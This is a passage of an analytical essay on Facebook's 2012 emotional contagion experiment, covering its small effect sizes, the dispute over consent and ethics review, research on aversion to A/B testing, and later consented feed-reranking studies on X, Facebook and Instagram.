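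People may also change what they post for reasons other than mood. Yarkoni imagines logging on to announce a great day at the beach and seeing that an acquaintance's father has just died. He might hold back his post out of tact, without feeling any sadder. It would take very few such decisions to produce an effect of 0.02. *Gratitude and Social Media*, a pilot experiment, shows that expression can change without a matching change in feeling. People who watched others exchange thanks on Facebook said they expressed more gratitude in person, but did not report feeling more grateful.

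Facebook's design encourages some kinds of expression too. A 2014 article on The Society Pages points out that the site had no dislike button and that nobody wants to "Like" the death of a grandmother, so people post cheerful things more readily whatever is in their feed. People may also write more cheerfully because they feel worse. Panger cites research suggesting that users who envy their friends' holiday photographs respond by posting flattering things about themselves, which LIWC would record as happiness spreading.

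Facebook could have measured feelings more directly. It later let people label a post with a feeling, such as "blessed" or "embarrassed", and *Once More with Feeling*, a paper by its own researchers, used those labels as the standard for what a writer felt. But labels are still public statements, so a short private questionnaire for a random sample of users would have been better.

### Two changes at once

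The authors had an answer to the suggestion that users merely copied their friends' language. Copying might explain why people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, but not why they also wrote more negative ones. They also argued that people were responding to emotion and not to news, because bad news should provoke a stronger reaction than good news and the two experiments had effects of similar size. (Barsade's committees had not shown stronger contagion of bad moods either.)

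In a journal article on the experiment, Panger objects that hiding positive posts also raises the share of negative ones. For example, a feed of 1,000 posts might have 468 positive, 224 negative and 308 neutral. Hiding half of the positive posts leaves 766 and raises the negative share from 22 to 29 per cent. Someone who copies the prevailing tone will then write more negative words without any change in mood.

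This calculation assumes that no post is both positive and negative. Many must be both, since one word of each kind is enough, but Kramer told Panger in a 2015 email that he did not know how many. If more than 46.8 per cent of negative posts also contained a positive word, hiding positive posts would have made the feed less negative. That is quite possible, because long posts are more likely to contain words of both kinds. Panger assumes that the share of negative posts rose, and one of his reasons is that users wrote more negative words, which is the result he is trying to explain.

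His objection is still a good one, because the experiment can't show which change in the feed people responded to. The paper concludes that friends' happy posts do not make people feel bad. But hiding those posts could have spared people some envy and also made their feeds gloomier, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Replacing the hidden posts with neutral ones would have kept the share of negative posts constant.

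### When a tiny effect matters

Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but give two reasons to take them seriously. The change to the feed was slight, and many other things in a person's day affect mood. Facebook is also so large that small effects add up. They estimate that an effect size of 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. In the experiment, the 155,000 people who saw fewer positive posts in their feeds wrote roughly 30,000 fewer positive words in a week.

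Adding up 30,000 missing words in this way doesn't show that anyone was worse off, because nobody experiences the total. Votes are different because an election adds them up, so a small average change in turnout can decide who governs. Yarkoni mentions a paper suggesting that a single Facebook message may have raised national turnout by up to 0.6 per cent. For mood, the distribution of the effect matters. An average shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved imperceptibly, or that one person in fifty moved by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. One reader of Yarkoni's post asked what the altered feed might do to someone contemplating suicide, which cannot be worked out from the published averages.

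Even a uniform shift in mood has some effect at the extremes. Suppose moods follow a bell curve and everyone's falls by 0.02 standard deviations. The share of people below the old cutoff for the lowest 5 per cent would rise to about 5.2 per cent, or roughly 2,000 more people in every million. That would be a public health concern if the shift lasted, but trivial if it vanished when people closed the page. Facebook's experiment ran for only a week.

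*Despite emotions, Facebook is not contagious* (2014) argues that each person's effect on their friends is too small for emotions to spread far on Facebook. Its author imagines having 100 friends, half of whom stop writing anything positive. The author would then write about one fewer positive word in a week. Each friend reads 70,000 words in that time, so the missing word would barely affect them. An emotion that weakens this much at each step will soon die out, like a disease whose carriers infect fewer than one other person on average.

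This is a convincing argument that moods don't spread through a population like an epidemic. It is less reassuring about mood steering, because a company that ranks everyone's feed can push all its users' moods in the same direction every day, even if users don't pass those moods on to one another.

The best recent evidence suggests that repeated attempts to influence people through their feeds have modest effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of consenting users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings, which used language models to promote constructive posts or add news. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard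 deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that this figure is important, partly because similar experiments found effects of similar size. The figure also corresponds to 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards each party, and Stray and colleagues put the long-run increase in the gap in warmth at 0.6 degrees a year. By that measure, six months of altered feeds undid two and a half years of polarization. This is a better argument than multiplying a small effect by a large population, because it compares the effect with a change that people already consider serious. Kramer and colleagues offered no such comparison for mood.

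### Later tests of contagion online

No direct replication of Kramer's experiment seems to have appeared, although the paper offered other researchers per-user data on request. Most follow-up work has observed people without changing what they saw. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) compared the emotions in people's tweets with those in the tweets they had been exposed to. It used a statistical model to discount some other explanations, but such a model cannot fully rule out a shared cause. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) addressed this problem by using rainfall as an outside influence on what people posted.

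Panger's data suggest that contagion is not strong. People were mostly winding down while browsing, and they did not tend to feel the emotions that were unusually common in Facebook posts and tweets. But he compared averages across many users, so he could easily have missed a small effect of particular posts on particular readers.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest modern equivalent of the Facebook experiment, though it measured symptoms instead of words. For six weeks, the researchers hid rude and hostile posts from a random subset of 664 Facebook, X and Reddit users. As in Kramer's design, one control group lost a matching share of posts at random. Hiding hostile posts raised scores on standard anxiety and depression questionnaires by 0.15 standard deviations, while random hiding had no effect. If hostility simply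 spread from posts to readers, hiding it should have lowered those scores.

The researchers' best explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hostile posts often come from people the reader knows, and hiding those posts removes news of what those people are arguing about. The sample is small, and the true effect on symptoms could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.25. For comparison, the paper cites experiments in which leaving Facebook for several weeks improved well-being by only 0.06 to 0.09.

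This does not contradict Kramer's result, because toxic posts are not the same as posts containing a negative word. The same people might write a little more cheerfully when their feed is more pleasant and still feel worse. A company that judged users' mood by word counts would then wrongly conclude that it was improving.

### What the users could have noticed

Kramer and colleagues state that people experienced the same emotions as their friends "without their awareness". Their experiment contains no evidence for this, because they didn't ask users about their moods or their feeds. Barsade did ask her students what they thought had influenced them.

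Users nevertheless had little chance of discovering the cause. Barsade's students could see the actor smile or scowl, but Facebook users could not tell from their feeds which posts had been hidden. Someone who visited a friend's page might have come across a happy post missing from the feed, but the News Feed always left some posts out. Yarkoni is "pretty sure" that most people realise Facebook constantly shapes what they see. Even if he is right, they would not have known that their feed had become gloomier that week, or that the company was testing how this affected their emotions.

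Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked participants whether their experience of social media had changed. The researchers' software hid hostile posts and moved the next post up to close the gap. Participants who no longer saw these posts were no more likely than the control group to report a change, although they had installed the software themselves and their symptoms had worsened.

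## The dispute over consent to the Facebook experiment

Facebook's users learned about the experiment from the news, almost two and a half years after it ended. The paper appeared online on 2 June 2014, and the uproar began at the end of the month. In *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, Robinson Meyer (2014) collected early reactions for The Atlantic. One Twitter user called the experiment terrifying, and another told Facebook's employees to quit. Even Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who had edited the paper, told the magazine that she was "a little creeped out, too".

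### Apologies, complaints and an expression of concern

On 29 June a Facebook spokesman answered that the company had "a strong internal review process". In a post that afternoon, Kramer apologised for how the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, but not for failing to ask people first. He also wrote that Facebook's review practices had "come a long way" since 2012, which suggests that they were weaker when he ran the experiment. Andrew Ledvina, a former data scientist at the company, wrote that no review board had examined decisions to run experiments for internal purposes while he worked there.

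Cornell announced on 30 June that its ethics board had not needed to review the study. On 3 July the journal published an Editorial Expression of Concern, which warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. In it, Verma wrote that obtaining consent and letting people opt out are best practice in most cases, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules behind that practice. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected those principles. The journal never retracted the paper, and the Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), a list of documents and commentary, cites a Washington Post report that the journal did not intend to investigate further.

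Also on 3 July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States. The strongest charge in EPIC's complaint, *In re: Facebook*, is that Facebook never told users it might test their behaviour. EPIC also accused Facebook of sharing users' data with university researchers, but Cornell maintained that its professor had seen only results. The timing weakens a third charge, that Facebook had broken a privacy settlement with the FTC, because the experiment took place in January 2012 and the settlement dates from July of that year.

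The Irish and British data protection authorities announced inquiries, and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the FTC. James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to the journal, the FTC, the federal office that oversees research on people, and Maryland's attorney general. None of these complaints and inquiries is known to have led to a penalty or a published ruling on the experiment.

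### What users had agreed to

The paper addresses consent in one sentence. It states that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which all users accept when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". It bases this on the fact that no researcher read the posts, so the claim about consent concerned the privacy of what users wrote, not Facebook's decision to hide their friends' posts from them.

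In January 2012 the September 2011 version of the policy was in force. It allowed Facebook to use people's information to provide its services, and gave examples such as keeping the site safe, measuring advertisements and suggesting friends. It did not contain the word "research". In May 2012, four months after the experiment, Facebook added a clause about "internal operations, including troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement".

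*Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reports that Facebook called the claim that it had done research without permission "complete fiction", because it had always asked to use people's information to provide and improve its services. That is a fair reading of the old policy, which gave only examples of how Facebook might use information. But the old and new wordings both cover what Facebook may do with information it receives, and neither tells users that Facebook may alter what they see to find out how they react. Even if the May clause had been in place in January, users would have known no more about the experiment.

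### What the Common Rule requires

The Common Rule is the set of US regulations that protects people who take part in research. It is called "common" because many federal agencies, fifteen at the time, adopted the same text. It applies to research that those agencies conduct or fund, and universities can promise to apply it more widely. Cornell had promised to apply it to all its research on people, regardless of who funded it.

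According to Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, the rule did not cover Facebook because the company took no federal research money and was not seeking approval for a drug or medical device. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) reports that President Clinton, among others, had favoured extending the rule to private research, but that most experts thought this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce. Grimmelmann argued that a Maryland law had already extended the rule to companies. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* called the results of this reading "nonsensical", since ordinary website testing would then need a board's approval.

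The Common Rule is still a reasonable standard, because the journal required its authors to follow it and the researchers claimed to have informed consent. The rule requires researchers to explain the purpose of the study, what will happen, any foreseeable risks and whom to contact with questions, and to make clear that taking part is voluntary. Facebook's policy did none of this for the experiment, so users had not given informed consent as the rule defines it.

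The experiment could still have been acceptable, because the rule also allows research without full consent. An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that reviews such studies, could waive or alter the consent requirement if the study met four conditions.

The research had to involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life. Facebook's experiment probably met this condition for most adults, since everyone has weeks in which their friends post little good news. But a board judges risk beforehand, so it could not have relied on the tiny average effect the paper later reported. The paper mentions no screening for depression, and Facebook acknowledged that some of the users may have been minors. The Common Rule normally requires a parent's permission for research on children, so a careful board would at least have restricted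 the experiment to adults.

A waiver also must not harm people's rights or welfare. Nobody has a right to a particular selection of posts, and Facebook could have changed its ranking for commercial reasons without asking. But EPIC points out that Facebook said on its help pages that the ranking depended on factors such as the number of comments and who wrote the post. Anyone who relied on that explanation would not have expected Facebook to hide a post because it was cheerful. Facebook presented these as only some of the factors, so it left something out but did not lie. A board could reasonably have decided either way.

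The case for a full waiver is weakest on practicability, because the rule allowed one only if researchers could not practicably do the study without it. Facebook could have asked users to join a study of the News Feed and explained the details later, much as Barsade did with her students. Telling them in advance that it would hide happy posts would have changed how they wrote. Facebook had about 800 million users, so one volunteer in every thousand would have been more than enough. Volunteers may differ from other users, but most psychologists accept that limitation.

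Finally, researchers had to give people further information afterwards whenever appropriate. The American Psychological Association's stricter code on deception requires psychologists to explain any deception by the end of data collection and to let people withdraw their data. The paper mentions no debriefing, although it would have been easy. Facebook had assigned people to groups by user ID, so it knew whom to tell and could have put a notice in their feeds. A notice after the last day could not have spoiled the results. The dating site OkCupid, which admitted in July 2014 that it had lied to some users about how well they matched, did inform them afterwards.

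A board could thus have approved much the same experiment on adults who had agreed to a vaguely described study and received an explanation at the end. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued in a blog post of 29 June that a board could legitimately have approved even the experiment Facebook ran. Even if she was right, no board had considered it under the Common Rule, which does not let researchers grant themselves a waiver.

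### How the study avoided university review

Two of the three authors were at Cornell, which did have a review board. According to Cornell's statement, Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock "had access only to results", so the board concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people. Michelle Meyer agreed that federal policy did not require the board to review the study, according to VentureBeat's report on the statement, *Cornell University*. Under federal guidance from 2008, a university is engaged in research mainly when its staff interact with the subjects or obtain information that identifies them. Helping to design what someone else will do to the subjects does not count as engagement.

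The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and Kramer alone with carrying it out and analysing the data. Cornell's spokesman, quoted in the Cornell Daily Sun (2014), said the Cornell researchers' part was limited to initial discussions with Facebook and analysis of the results. The two accounts conflict on who analysed the data, but both suggest that the Cornell researchers were involved before the experiment began.

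This makes the journal's review of the paper look worse. Fiske had asked about ethics and understood from the authors that Cornell's board had approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset", a phrase she quotes in an email printed in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. She did not want to second-guess the board. But the board had only decided that it had nothing to review, and had not approved the work. Although the data existed by the time the board considered the matter, they did not exist when the authors designed the experiment.

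Facebook had no legal duty to seek review, Cornell's board disclaimed responsibility for the experiment because Facebook had run it, and the journal relied on Cornell. By the same reasoning, a psychologist could design a harmful experiment, have a company run it, and publish the aggregate results without any board considering the participants. One commentator on The Laboratorium's list titled his post "How to Circumvent Your IRB in 4 Easy Steps".

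Federal funding would have closed this gap by bringing the study directly under the Common Rule. Cornell's first press release named the Army Research Office as a funder, but the university later corrected the release and said the study had received no outside funding.

### Grimmelmann's case and Meyer's

Grimmelmann mainly argued that accepting terms of service is not informed consent, and he was right under the Common Rule's definition. He also argued that Facebook had failed to meet even the lower standards of commerce. It labels advertisements, so people can at least tell when someone has paid to influence them, but it did not label the altered feeds. He said the research aimed to find out whether Facebook could "make you feel bad without you noticing", and that it had succeeded. The experiment did not show that anyone felt bad, but his complaint about the hidden purpose does not depend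 on that.

Another of Grimmelmann's arguments is too broad. Katy Waldman quotes him in Slate as saying that exposing people to something that changes their psychological state is experimentation and requires informed consent. By that standard, newspaper headlines, film trailers and every change to a news feed would also require consent. *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) makes the narrower claim that scientific experiments on users raise serious legal and ethical problems when they have neither consent nor institutional oversight.

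Michelle Meyer thought this put the burden in the wrong place. In July 2014 she published a comment in *Nature*, "Misjudgements will drive social trials underground", which 32 other ethicists signed. They wrote that the experiment was controversial but not an egregious breach of ethics or law. Companies already study their customers for profit, they argued, and if the public punishes only those that publish their findings, companies will keep experimenting but stop publishing, which leaves everyone worse off.

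The public knows about Kramer's experiment only because he published it, and a company that ran the same test and kept quiet would have escaped criticism. This is a strong argument against singling out published research, but it does not show that users' consent was unnecessary. One could equally conclude that companies' unpublished experiments on mood also need outside review, although regulators would then have to find out about them.

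Meyer also argues that Facebook never asked users whether they agreed to its usual ranking, and that nobody had shown this ranking was good for them. In her view, few people would have protested if Facebook had shown everyone fewer negative posts, yet it faced an outcry when it gave that feed to some users and compared them with others. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, calls this pattern the A/B illusion, after the A/B test, which compares two versions of something. People object to testing A against B but accept either one, untested, for everyone. She later told Nautilus, in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, that she did not want practices to depend on the intuitions of whoever happens to become a chief executive.

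### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) then tested whether the illusion exists. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that he prints it on every doctor's badge, some that he puts up posters, and some that he randomly assigns patients to one method or the other to see which works better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

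Health professionals reacted much like everyone else. In the four experiments where the researchers coded participants' comments, 18 per cent of those who read about a test complained that nobody had obtained consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about an untested policy made that complaint, although nobody in those stories had asked for consent either.

A rival team thought much of this was an artefact. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, compare an experiment with giving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30 per cent of people can't have dairy and a different 30 per cent can't have peanuts, each dessert is bad for 30 per cent, but the experiment is objectionable to 60 per cent. None of them needs to dislike experiments. The 2019 results for seven policies outside hospitals fit this explanation well:

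| Subject of the policy | Object to A (%) | Object to B (%) | A and B added | Object to the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
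| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

Objections to the test exceeded the sum of objections to the two policies only for poverty, by 0.3 points. However, that sum is an upper limit on how many people dislike at least one policy, because it double-counts anyone who dislikes both. Dietvorst and colleagues allowed for this overlap by pairing ratings of A with ratings of B as if one person had given both. The worse policy in each pair then averaged 3.44, and the experiments averaged 3.48. In six studies of their own, reported in *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019), people accepted a corporate experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception and no consent.

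The obvious remedy was to have each person rate both policies and the test, as Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did with 1,955 people and five scenarios in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. In four scenarios, people on average rated the test below whichever policy they liked less. In the fifth, about self-driving cars, they rated it above. Overall, 24 per cent objected to the test but to neither policy, so some people do object to experiments themselves. This aversion is far from universal, since 37 per cent ranked the test as the best of the three options.

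Researchers still dispute how widely this holds. In 2023 Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis replicated one of the original studies but did not find general aversion in six variations on it, though some measures still showed aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the variations changed many things at once, including the questions and the number of hospitals people judged.

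None of these scenarios involved anyone's mood, and the illusion can explain the anger at Facebook only if people would have accepted both feeds. They might well have accepted one with fewer negative posts, but they seem much less likely to have accepted Facebook hiding half of their friends' happy posts from everyone. Dietvorst and colleagues cite Facebook as a case in which people disliked what the company did to users, not that it ran a test. For the half of the experiment that hid happy posts, this seems a better explanation than the illusion.

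### What changed afterwards

In October 2014 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced closer review of research on deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, by a panel of the company's staff. A study like Kramer's would presumably have gone to that panel. But its members would be judging their own employer's experiments, and the policy did not promise to ask users for consent or to debrief them. The Laboratorium's list includes a report that legal experts were unimpressed.

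Little changed outside Facebook. The Common Rule still does not cover most private companies, and the dispute produced no public ruling on whether terms of service can count as consent to an experiment on mood. The journal's notice warned other researchers that publishing such data could embarrass them, but a company could still run an experiment and have university researchers help write it up. Companies also run tests they do not publish. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, a 2022 guide for health researchers, warns that social media platforms do not ask users for consent to A/B tests and that users rarely know a test is taking place.

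## An experiment that re-ranked X feeds with users' consent

Jeffrey Hancock, who co-authored the Facebook experiment, later helped run one that asked for participants' consent first. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) altered what 1,256 Americans saw on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign. They tested whether posts hostile to political opponents make readers colder towards the other party, and how those posts affect readers' emotions. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

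### Reordering a feed without X's help

The researchers didn't need X's permission because participants installed a browser extension, a small program that can change the web pages they visit, as an ad blocker does. Outside researchers had mostly had to use more limited methods. For example, *Engagement user satisfaction and the amplification of divisive content on social media* surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest from people they followed. This method shows what an algorithm selects, but not how a different feed would affect someone over a week of ordinary browsing.

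The extension and the researchers' server worked in five steps.

1. When a participant opened X's "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the batch of about 35 posts from X before the browser displayed it, and sent it to the server.
2. A small language model picked out the political posts. The researchers had trained it on tweets that GPT-4 had labelled, and it agreed well with human judges.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model made by OpenAI, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, such as whether it expressed dislike of opposing partisans, support for partisan violence or distrust of people in general. A post with at least four yes answers counted as hostile.
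4. The server moved hostile posts down or inserted extra ones, depending on the participant's group.
5. The browser displayed the new feed, about three seconds late. Control groups had the same delay but saw X's original order.

To demote a post, the server multiplied its position by its number of yes answers and by ten. A post in third place with four yes answers therefore moved down

3 × 4 × 10 = 120 places.

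Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team "didn't remove anything" (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*). The posts did stay in the feed, but half of the participants viewed fewer than about 94 posts a day, so many would never have scrolled far enough to see those ranked lower. Participants in this group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than their control group.

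Adding posts was harder because the researchers could not access all the posts X might have shown. They took hostile posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning, which raised exposure by only 23 per cent.

### Anger and sadness in the feed

The researchers recruited adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans and paid them $20 for finishing. They randomly assigned each person to an experiment that reduced hostile posts (727 people finished) or one that increased them (529 finished), and then to a treatment or control group. They left all feeds unchanged for three days to provide a baseline, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days.

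During this time, yellow posts occasionally appeared in the feed with a slider for participants to rate either how warmly they felt towards the other party or how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt. Participants also completed surveys before the experiment and the day after it. The table gives each difference from the control group, with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
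|---|---|---|
| Warmth to other party, in feed (0–100) | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Warmth to other party, final survey (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, in feed (0–100) | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in feed (0–100) | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |
| Calm, in feed (0–100) | +2.92 (−0.15 to 5.99) | −2.69 (−6.09 to 0.70) |
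| Excitement, in feed (0–100) | +1.47 (−1.91 to 4.84) | −0.09 (−3.75 to 3.57) |
| Anger, final survey (1–5) | −0.12 (−0.26 to 0.02) | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.17) |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth in the final survey with three years or more of rising hostility between American partisans. But the intervals are wide, and by the same conversion the first change could equal anything from about two months to nearly six years. The effect didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

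The changes in anger and sadness are clearer, though modest. The slider labelled 0 as "none at all" and 25 as "a little", so five points is a fifth of the distance between them. The paper's conclusion that the feeds had no effect on calm or excitement is too strong for calm, since both estimates go in the expected direction and the one for fewer hostile posts narrowly misses significance. Pooling the two estimates gives a change of 2.8 points, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 5.1, although nobody planned that analysis in advance.

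Because of where the sliders appeared, both experiments mostly compared people who had just scrolled past a hostile post with people who hadn't. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the control group saw the slider directly after a hostile post, while the treatment group saw it where that post would have been. In the other experiment, the treatment group saw the slider after an inserted post, while the control group saw it at a similarly random position with no inserted post. This would explain why inserting about 11 posts a day changed anger as much as demoting 85 did. It also fits the view of the psychologist Jeanne Tsai, another of the researchers, who says in Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) that such posts "hijack their attention by making people feel bad the moment they see it".

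In the final survey, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the four emotions, and the researchers infer that the effects were probably short-lived. The wording of the question makes this less certain. According to the study's data files (2025), it asked how often people had felt each emotion "while reading social media like Twitter/X last week", the same week in which the sliders had shown differences. Participants may not have noticed or remembered feeling angrier or calmer than usual. The researchers did not measure emotions again later, and *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* (Piccardi, 2025) lists long-term effects among the questions still to study.

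The experiment also doesn't establish that readers caught the writers' emotions. The language model scored posts for hostility, not for anger or sadness. A Democrat who reads a furious post about Republicans may catch the writer's fury, or may get angry at what the Republicans supposedly did. Hostile posts also made people sadder, which is hard to explain as copying. Less hostility isn't always better for readers. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding rude posts worsened anxiety and depression, perhaps because people felt lonelier.

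### What participants knew and what they noticed

Participants consented before installing the extension and could withdraw at any time without penalty. A university review board had approved the study. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants knew the researchers would alter their feeds, but not whether they would see more or fewer hostile posts. The researchers deliberately gave them only essential information about the study's purpose.

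Participants therefore gave real but incomplete consent. Unlike Facebook's users in 2012, they knew roughly what would happen and how to refuse, but they did not know that they might be in a group whose feeds would make them angrier. The researchers argue that this added no risk, because the inserted posts already existed on X. Their later guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), advises others to debrief participants by explaining the study's purpose and disclosing any manipulation or deception.

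At the end, the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X in any way. About 74 per cent said they had noticed nothing, and the figure was almost the same in all four groups:

| Group | Noticed no effect (%) |
|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 73.4 |
| Control for that experiment | 76.4 |
| More hostile posts | 72.9 |
| Control for that experiment | 73.7 |

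Most of the other answers had nothing to do with the reordering. One person, for example, was annoyed at having to use a laptop. About 4 per cent had seen more political posts, but these people were spread evenly across the groups, and the campaign itself probably explains the increase. The researchers also trained a program to guess from people's answers whether they had been in a treatment or a control group, and it did no better than chance.

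The participants had installed the software themselves and knew it was changing their feeds. They also kept seeing yellow posts with questions about anger and the other party, which hinted at what the study was testing. If they couldn't tell what had changed, users who have no reason to suspect anything are even less likely to. However, the question was about their experience of X, not their mood, so it could have missed people who noticed feeling angrier but blamed the election.

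A common worry about asking for consent is that people who know about an experiment behave differently. Here the treatment and control groups knew the same things and couldn't tell which group they were in, so their knowledge can't easily explain the differences between them. A smaller concern is that it could have changed the size of the effects, for instance if the sliders made everyone pay more attention to their feelings. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an experiment on the social network Bluesky, was similarly open with participants, telling them in its instructions that they might or might not notice a difference in their feeds.

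### Compared with leaving Facebook or Instagram

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic intervention than a change in ranking. They paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both platforms, placed invitations at the top of users' feeds. The main sample had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying away for only the first week. Offering both groups money to deactivate reduced the risk that people would report feeling better merely because they expected to.

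Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and Allcott and colleagues combined the three answers into an index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. They compare these effects with the average of 0.27 standard deviations for psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The Facebook effect is about 22 per cent of that average and the Instagram effect about 15 per cent, though the paper prints these two percentages in the wrong order.

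The X paper does not express its effects on emotion in standard deviations, but its confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. For anger in the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the margin of error is 2.63 points, which makes the standard error 2.63 / 1.96 = 1.34. With about 287 people in each group, that implies

standard deviation ≈ 1.34 / √(2/287) ≈ 16

d ≈ 5.05 / 16 ≈ 0.3.

This is an upper limit, because the analysis had removed the variation that people's baseline answers could predict. Even so, the effect on anger may be several times as large as that of leaving Facebook for five extra weeks.

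These results don't show that reordering a feed improves people's mood more than quitting does. The sliders measured reactions within moments of a hostile post, while Allcott's questions covered a month of life, most of it spent on other things. People who left Facebook also shifted about three-quarters of the freed time to other apps. The final X survey allows a fairer comparison because, like Allcott's study, it used five-step scales of how often people had felt an emotion. Leaving Facebook raised happiness by 0.053 steps. The X survey's margin of error for anger was 0.14 steps, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

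The deactivation study also gives an idea of what consent would have cost Facebook in 2012. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 78,000 people in two groups. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users whom Meta invited in 2020, about 0.19 per cent ended up in the main sample. At that rate, Facebook would have had to invite

78,000 / 0.0019 ≈ 41 million people,

or about one in twenty of its users at the time. Far more people would presumably accept a slightly different feed than would give up Facebook for weeks, so the real number would probably have been lower. Asking would have taken effort and perhaps money, but it was feasible.

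### People who did not volunteer

The X sample was narrow. More than 5,600 people began the screening and 1,256 finished the study. Many dropped out for technical reasons, since the extension worked only in two desktop browsers, which excluded most people who use X on a phone. The researchers also turned away anyone whose feed was less than 5 per cent political, about a quarter of those they screened. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello points out that the volunteers had to be willing to let someone alter their experience of X. Another computer scientist, Walter Quattrociocchi, warns that the heated campaign may have made people more emotionally sensitive.

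The researchers prepared weights that correct some of this by matching their sample to X users in general by party, education and race. But weights can't correct for whatever makes a person refuse to install a stranger's software. In the deactivation study, fewer than 1 per cent of those invited finished, and Allcott and colleagues caution against generalising to the rest. If people who are prone to depression are less likely to volunteer, for example, an experiment could find a harmless average effect and miss the people it would hurt most. That is a reason to interpret the results carefully, but it doesn't justify experimenting on people who haven't agreed and would bear that risk without knowing it.

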